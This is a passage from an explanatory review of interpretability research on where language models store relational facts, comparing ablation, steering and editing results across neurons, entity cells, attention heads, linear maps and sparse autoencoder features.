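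The further tests are much more convincing, at least in Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results. For 99% of the entities, the top cell was in the first six of the 28 layers, which wouldn't happen by chance. Multiplying the value of Barack Obama's cell by −3 cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 99.6%. In this kind of test, 131 of the 200 cells clearly affected recall about their own entity without disrupting the model generally.

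Multiplying by −3 may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on the cell, because it pushes the model away from Obama, while zeroing only removes a signal for him.

In a second, opposite test, Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average representation of all the entities, and activated the cell for one entity. For 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell. Activating one cell nearly always worked as well as activating several. But they chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and they warn that this makes the result optimistic.

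The cells respond to more than spelling. The cell for Paris stayed the same when the name was written in other scripts, and the cell for Obama stayed the same for most misspellings. But names still seem to matter, because a few entities share a cell when their names end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured the units. Troy shares a cell with Helen of Troy, Madrid with Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan.

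Other model families gave weaker results.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, cells that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The second column counts entities for which activating up to five units worked. Llama-2 wasn't tested, and the results for Llama-3.1 and OpenLLaMA give little reason to expect clear entity cells in it. All the entities are popular ones from a single dataset, the questions cover few relations, and most of the scores are based only on the first token of the answer.

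### Editing from the entity's side and the relation's side

The studies above mostly start from the subject or the whole fact, but Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, also started from the relation. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they added noise to the words that express the relation, which made the right answer less likely. They then restored one internal state at a time to its undisturbed value and measured how much of the answer's probability this recovered.

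Earlier work that added noise to the subject suggested that the important states were in the lower and middle feed-forward layers. When noise was added to the relation, the important states were in higher feed-forward layers and middle-to-upper attention layers. Word order may explain part of the difference. In "Cadillac is headquartered in", the relation comes after the subject and right before the answer, so its information doesn't have to move as far.

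They also edited facts from each side and tested the effect on both entity and relation knowledge. These are the success rates with ROME.

| Edited side | Model | Entity knowledge | Relation knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | GPT-2 XL | 27.9% | 100.0% |
| Relation | GPT-J | 31.0% | 100.0% |
| Entity | GPT-2 XL | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| Entity | GPT-J | 100.0% | 91.4% |

Edits from the entity's side mostly carried over to the relation, but edits from the relation's side hardly carried over to the entity. Wei and colleagues conclude that models store the two separately, because otherwise changing either part of the same triple should have the same effect.

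The results don't fully support that conclusion. Five different editing methods scored between 22% and 28% on entity knowledge in GPT-2 XL after relation edits. One of them was ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on locating the fact. Since the gap appears with all five methods, it may come from how the two tests are built. Niu and colleagues also cite Hase and others (2023), who found that the places where restoring a state helps most don't match the places where editing works best.

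The asymmetry fits a practical complaint about editing. *Relation Also Knows*, a 2025 study, attributes overly broad edits to neglect of the relation. If so, an edit tied mainly to "Cadillac" could also change answers to other questions about Cadillac. Neither study shows how many neurons a relation needs. They suggest only that looking for a fact through its subject can miss what the relation contributes.

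### What this implies for a relation's ablation curve

These accounts predict different results when Liu and colleagues zero the 3,000 neurons ranked for company_hq and test companies that weren't in the ranking prompts.

| If company_hq facts depend on | Expected result on the new companies |
|---|---|
| A few neurons private to each fact | Almost no loss |
| One cell for each company | Almost no loss |
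| Fact neurons that partly overlap within the relation | Some loss, mostly of facts with a small lead |
| Neurons for each way of asking | Large loss with the original wording, smaller with others |
| Several interchangeable groups for each fact | Little loss until the ranking has reached every group |

The first two predictions follow because neurons tied to a single test company would not be expected to rank high. Suppose each fact depended on four hidden units of its own, and losing any one of them erased the fact. A random set of 3,000 outputs silences about 0.7% of the hidden units in Llama-2-7B, so it would erase only one or two of 50 facts. The actual losses for most relations were far larger. Neurons specific to one fact and entity cells may exist in Llama-2, but they can't explain most of the loss.

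Query neurons are harder to rule out as an explanation, because the prompts used to rank neurons for company_hq had the same wording as the prompts used to test them. English neurons also matter for questions in other languages, which counts against the idea that query neurons respond only to particular words. Still, the low consistency of facts in Llama-2-7B is a good reason to expect that removing the neurons would do less damage when the question is rephrased. Interchangeable groups of neurons are one possible reason why 78 of 103 facts survived the loss of either of two sets of neurons but not the loss of both.

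The studies also found these neurons at different depths. Entity cells are in the first layers of Qwen2.5, most of the ranked relation neurons are in the middle layers of Llama-2, and knowledge neurons are in the last layers of BERT. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but this order is what one would expect if a model first identifies the company, then works out what is being asked about it, and finally chooses the word to produce. Damage at any of these steps could make the model give the wrong location for Cadillac's headquarters. One neuron could then be decisive for recognising Cadillac, while thousands contribute to the relation and four more influence how strongly the model favours "Detroit".

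## Are relations more compact in attention heads, directions or sparse features?

A relation that involves thousands of neurons may still have a simple form, because neurons are only one way to divide up a model's computation. Researchers have also described relations as directions, linear maps, sets of attention heads and learned features. Some of these descriptions use far fewer units than the 3,000 neurons in the main Llama-2 experiments, but an attention head or a direction contains much more than a neuron.

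### A direction that uses every neuron

Suppose that a layer has just two neurons, with values $a$ and $b$, and that later layers read two signals from them:

$$p=\frac{a+b}{2},\qquad q=\frac{a-b}{2}.$$

| Question | $a$ | $b$ | Headquarters signal $p$ | Father signal $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| company_hq | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| person_father | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each signal uses both neurons equally, so neither relation has a neuron of its own. Zeroing $b$ leaves $a=1$ on both kinds of question, so both signals are 0.5 and later layers can't distinguish headquarters from fathers. Average precision would rank $b$ first for company_hq, because its value is highest on exactly those questions, but ablating it harms person_father just as much.

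An experimenter who knew the direction could do better. Subtracting $p$ from both $a$ and $b$ sets the headquarters signal to zero and doesn't change the father signal at all. The same operation works for any number of neurons. If $x$ is the vector of their values and $v$ is a direction of length 1, then

$$x' = x-(v\cdot x)\,v$$

removes whatever $x$ contains along $v$ and nothing else.

If $n$ neurons contribute equally to a signal that encodes a relation, zeroing $k$ of them leaves a fraction $1-k/n$ of the signal. A signal spread evenly over all 11,008 hidden neurons in one layer of Llama-2-7B would keep 73% of its strength after 3,000 were zeroed. The relation would count as distributed over neurons, even though removing a single direction would destroy it and little else.

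However, a direction that seems to mark a relation is easy to find. With 4,096 coordinates, a linear rule can separate almost any 300 prompts into two groups, even if the groups are random. A direction therefore has to separate new prompts correctly before it can be taken to mark the relation, and only an intervention can show that the model uses the direction.

### Linear maps from subject to object

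Hernandez and colleagues looked for a simple form in the whole step from subject to object. Let $s$ be the model's vector for the subject at a middle layer and $o$ the vector from which it produces the object. For each relation they tested the approximation

$$o \approx W s + b.$$

They computed how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$ for a few examples and averaged the results to get the matrix $W$. A good map for company_hq should turn the vector for a new company into one that yields the right city.

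The approximation works well for roughly half of the relations tested. It works badly for others, even when the model itself answers correctly. It fails most clearly on relations whose objects are names of people or companies, such as company_ceo. The model must compute those answers in some less linear way.

Most of this evidence tests prediction by comparing the map's answers with the model's. Hernandez and colleagues also tested an intervention, using the map in reverse to work out how to change $s$ so that the model would name a different object. Neither test measures how many neurons are involved, and a linear map isn't necessarily small. In GPT-J, $W$ has about 16.8 million entries. The map for landmark_continent could be much simpler, because it only has to produce one of seven vectors, which span at most six dimensions apart from the bias.

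### Reading the relation from attention heads

Popovič and Färber asked where in a model a linear classifier can best recognise a relation. They used 16 relations from FewRel, a dataset of sentences that each express one relation, and four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt showed a sentence with the subject and object blanked out, and the researchers recorded the model's internal values just before it filled in the object.

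In the main test, the classifier chose between five relations after seeing five examples of each. Its inputs were single coordinates of the vectors that attention heads add to the residual stream. For each relation, Popovič and Färber kept the 3,000 coordinates with the highest average precision, using Liu and colleagues' method. They compared these coordinates with several other inputs. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B; guessing would score 20%.

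| Input to the classifier | Five examples per relation | One example per relation |
|---|---|---|
| Each head's contribution | 91.1% | 42.8% |
| Attention output as a whole | 86.8% | 58.9% |
| Each head's contribution, passed through the feed-forward layer | 90.0% | 40.1% |
| Feed-forward state as a whole | 85.9% | 38.4% |
| Each head's contribution from the subject's last token only | 64.6% | 28.8% |

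With five examples, separate heads were the best input in all four models. The last row suggests that much of the information about the relation comes from words other than the subject's name.

With only one example of each relation, keeping the heads separate worked worse than using the attention output as a whole, probably in part because of the selection step. The 8B model has 1,024 heads that each write to 4,096 coordinates, which gives about 4.2 million candidates. With one positive example and four negative ones, a fifth of these would get a perfect average precision by chance, so the choice of 3,000 candidates is close to arbitrary. With five positives and twenty negatives, only about 80 would get a perfect score by chance.

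Even with a much smaller set of 200 coordinates per relation, the 8B model's accuracy was still 84.0%. The classifier only needs enough information to distinguish the relation from four others, so this doesn't mean that 200 units hold the relation.

Popovič and Färber then made the classifier choose between all 16 relations, and its performance varied widely. Here are some of the results for the 8B model. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and the number of possible objects comes from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

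| Relation | Distinct objects in Wikidata | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation | 88 | 99.2% |
| Position played on a team | 408 | 84.6% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76.1% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 46.5% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 39.8% |

Relations with fewer possible objects were generally easier to recognise. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' suggestion that such relations may depend on fewer critical neurons, and star_constellation was also one of the easiest relations to damage in Llama-2-7B. But mothers are also hard to recognise here because the other options include children and spouses, and the sentences about constellations are worded more alike. Popovič and Färber checked whether the classifier simply relied on telltale words and found only a weak correlation, about 0.1, between how characteristic a word was of the relation and how much it contributed to the prediction.

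They also measured how many heads each classifier relied on. If $x_m$ is the value of coordinate $m$, and $\Delta w_m$ is how much more weight it has for the predicted relation than for the alternatives, the score of head $h$ is

$$\text{HeadScore}_h=\sum_{m\text{ from }h}\Delta w_m\,x_m.$$

They ranked the heads by the absolute size of this score and counted how many it took to reach 95% of the total. Classifiers that relied on fewer heads tended to be more precise.

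This evidence comes from decoding. Popovič and Färber point out that the scores explain the classifier's decision, not the model's computation. If fifty heads carried the same signal, a classifier might use only three of them. It might also rely on a head whose signal the model does not use.

The number of heads isn't comparable with the number of neurons either, because each head in an 8B Llama model computes 128 numbers per token and mixes information from every earlier position. This difference in size may help explain why Liu and colleagues found no consistent drop when they ablated attention neurons. A head in Llama-2-7B has 384 query, key and value outputs, so ablating 3,000 scattered neurons could leave nearly every head largely intact.

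### Heads for one relation or for all

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* tests attention heads by removing them, but it targets a copying error. After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model is more likely to answer "Tokyo". This tendency to reuse earlier words is called contextual entrainment. Previous work found heads that contribute to it and described each as largely specific to one relation.

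The researchers studied 19 relations in Llama-3.1-8B, from countries and capitals to animals and their kinds. For each relation, they gave every attention head an adjustable mask and used gradient descent to find the heads whose removal most favored the right answer over the copied one. They kept the top 80 of the model's 1,024 heads. They also ran the search on all the relations mixed together to get a shared set of 80.

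Suppose the right answer leads by 4 points without the distracting sentence and by 1 point with it, so the distraction lowers the lead by 3 points. If ablation raises the lead from 1 to 5, a gain of 4 points, the recovery is 4/3, or about 1.33. A value above 1 means that the ablation more than cancels the distraction's effect.

Attention heads found using one relation raised the right answer's lead by 4.72 points on that relation, by 3.16 on relations from the same broad family and by 2.80 on relations from other families. So about 60% of the effect carried over to other families. The shared set of 80 heads had 33 in common with the average single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and 75 of the 80 appeared in at least one single-relation set.

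The number of shared heads ablated also mattered.

| Shared heads ablated | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 40 | 0.72 |
| 80 | 1.46 |

The effect doesn't come from just a few of the highest-ranked heads. But the search chose heads for their joint effect, so a different set of 20 might do much better than 0.21.

To check for side effects, the researchers asked ordinary questions, with no distracting sentence, about relations from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three.

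| Heads ablated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9% |
| Shared set | 84.1% |
| Sets for one relation (average) | 78.5% |
| Set for countries and capitals | 72.2% |

Searching on one relation therefore damaged ordinary recall more than searching on all of them. The paper suggests that a narrow search mixes heads that copy with heads that help the model complete the relation normally. But judging from the percentages, about two thirds of the answers lost to the set of heads found for countries and capitals were about star constellations.

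Zero ablation may exaggerate the role of these heads. When the researchers replaced the shared heads' outputs at the last position with their outputs on the same question without the distracting sentence, they recovered 60% of the lost lead. This intervention was gentler than zero ablation because it used realistic values and changed only one position, but it shows that the heads carry some of the distracting signal.

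These results come from intervention, unlike the classifier results. They show that a search for one relation can return heads that mostly serve many relations. They don't show how many heads a model needs to recall company_hq, because the search favored heads whose removal helped the model, not heads whose removal impaired that recall.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately to rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few learned directions:

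$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ belongs to one feature, and $f_i$ is how active that feature is. Most $f_i$ are zero for any given token. In the two-neuron example, a good autoencoder would learn one direction for headquarters and another for fathers, although both directions use the same neurons.

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) used such features to look for relations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They had 16,384 features for each layer. Their main test covered the capital, currency and language of ten countries, and the model answered every question correctly.

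To extract a component, they ran a prompt such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by three worked examples, and kept every feature that was among the five most active at any token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activity across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens. The remaining linked groups were the candidate components. They zeroed each group in turn, and only two or three had much effect on the answer.

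The researchers then chose, partly by hand, the groups that seemed to represent the country or the relation. For the relation, they kept only the features that appeared for every country. This removes features for particular capitals, which would otherwise be a problem when the test uses the same ten countries.

Their ablations distinguish losing an entity from losing a relation unusually well. Before ablation, the model assigned a 97% probability to "Beijing" as China's capital.

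| Component removed | Most likely next words |
|---|---|
| None | Beijing (97%) |
| China | Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%), Rome (9.5%) |
| Capital city | the (12%), China (6.7%), Beijing (6.4%) |

Without the China component, the model still named capitals but no longer named China's. Without the component for capitals, it no longer clearly answered with a city.

Removing the currency component had a much smaller effect. The probability of "Yuan" fell from 80% to 59%, and that of "Naira" for Nigeria from 93% to 62%, but both remained the model's top predictions. The component matters, but the model could name the currency without it.

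Deng and colleagues got stronger results by steering. They zeroed the component for the relation in the question and amplified the component for another relation. When asked for China's capital, the model might then name China's currency.

| Task | Success when steering to another relation |
|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 93% |
| Translation into Spanish, French or German | 98% |
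| Changes to a verb, such as its past tense | 23% |

These questions were worded differently from the prompts used to find the components, a check that the Llama-2 experiments lack. The researchers chose the amplification strength that worked best on these same questions, but this hardly matters for countries, because success stayed above 80% over a wide range of strengths. The method failed completely for synonyms, antonyms and the past tense. The researchers suggest that attention heads may represent these relations better.

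The components are small compared with the number of features available. In the plots for the verb tasks, none has more than about 120 features. Even that number may overstate their size, because the autoencoders at every layer read the same residual stream. A signal that one layer writes can appear as a separate feature in each of the next ten layers, and the correlation rule is designed to link such features.

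When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature for each country and relation, they could still steer the model to another relation in 83% of cases on the country questions, compared with 93% for whole components. They take the gap as evidence that populations of features represent concepts, but it is at least as striking that one feature was usually enough to change the relation.

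To test selectivity, they ablated components and asked the model other questions. After they ablated the components for country facts, accuracy was 100% on other country facts and on verbs, and 93% on translation. These scores show selectivity only if the ablation also damaged the target fact, and the model still ranked the right currency first after its component was ablated. Ablating the verb components, which were the least reliable, reduced accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

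Features can also miss part of what the model uses. In a smaller experiment with transcoders instead of autoencoders, steering succeeded in only about 27% of cases. For some prompts, ablating nearly all the most active features didn't change the answer. The researchers think some of the relevant information was in the error, the part of the feed-forward layer's output that the transcoder doesn't reproduce. A small set of features may therefore be compact only because it leaves out information the model uses.

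### Are neurons just as compact?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges the idea that finding a small set of components requires learned features. Its main test is subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", a model should score "are" above "is", and the researchers measured how much higher Llama-3.1-8B scored the correct verb. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, each with one singular and one plural subject, and tested them on 40 other pairs.

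If $m(C)$ is the average lead when only the neurons in the set $C$ keep their real values and all the others take their averages, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ means that every neuron takes its average. The second measure, completeness, has the same formula but keeps everything except $C$. A perfect set would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second. This combines a keep-only test with a removal test.

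About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both, and sets of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. The result depended heavily on two choices. One was to count hidden units instead of the outputs of the feed-forward layers, which made the sets about 100 times smaller. A plausible reason is that the model applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes individual units more likely to have a meaning, while nothing similar singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. This may also be why the down outputs had so little effect on their own when Liu and colleagues ranked them.

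The other choice was the ranking method. With integrated gradients, neurons still looked somewhat less compact than features. The gap closed with RelP, which computes gradients while holding the model's attention weights, scaling factors and part of each gate fixed. The neurons were the same in both cases, so some of their apparent spread came from the ranking method.

Subject–verb agreement is far simpler than company_hq because it has only two possible answers. The averages also preserve whatever all the sentences have in common, so the 200 neurons are those that distinguish singular from plural, not all the neurons the model needs to produce a verb. For the same reason, a test on company_hq prompts alone would miss a neuron that was equally active for every company.

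A second experiment tests relations more directly. The researchers asked the chat version of the model 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Answering this one requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the top five answers. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the neurons in a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When the researchers suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of another state.

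They then rescaled just one of the "say a capital" neurons on all 50 questions. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. It is the best evidence here that a single neuron can matter greatly to a relation. It doesn't show that the neuron serves only that relation, because the test had no questions about anything else. The state was also an unusually strong alternative answer, since the model has to work out the state to find the capital.

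Although all these results come from interventions, the neuron counts aren't directly comparable with those for Llama-2. The researchers counted the same hidden unit at two token positions as two neurons, so the 257 neurons may represent fewer than 257 different units. Keeping or changing a unit at one position is also a smaller intervention than silencing it throughout the prompt, as Liu and colleagues did.

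### What one unit contains

The counts in these studies look very different, but so do the units.

| Unit | Number reported | What one unit contains |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron in the Llama-2 ablations | 3,000 in the main test | One number at every token |
| Linear map | 1 per relation | A matrix with 16.8 million entries in GPT-J |
| Attention head in the copying study | 80 | 128 numbers at every token, and a choice of which tokens to read |
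| Sparse autoencoder feature | 1 for most of the steering effect on country facts | A direction across the whole residual stream at one layer |
| Neuron in the Dallas question | 257 | One hidden unit at one token |

Neurons and directions can be compared by how many bits it takes to specify them. Choosing 3,000 neurons from 835,584 takes about 28,700 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices. A direction with 4,096 coordinates takes about as many if each coordinate is recorded to seven bits. So a single direction may be no shorter to describe than a list of 3,000 neurons, although it could be far more selective.

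A sparse autoencoder feature takes less information to specify, because the autoencoder has already learned the directions. Choosing one of the 16,384 features at a given layer takes only 14 bits. The autoencoder is large, but its training used no labels for relations, so when one of its features controls whether a model names a capital or a currency, that is better evidence of a compact form than a direction fitted to prompts about those relations.
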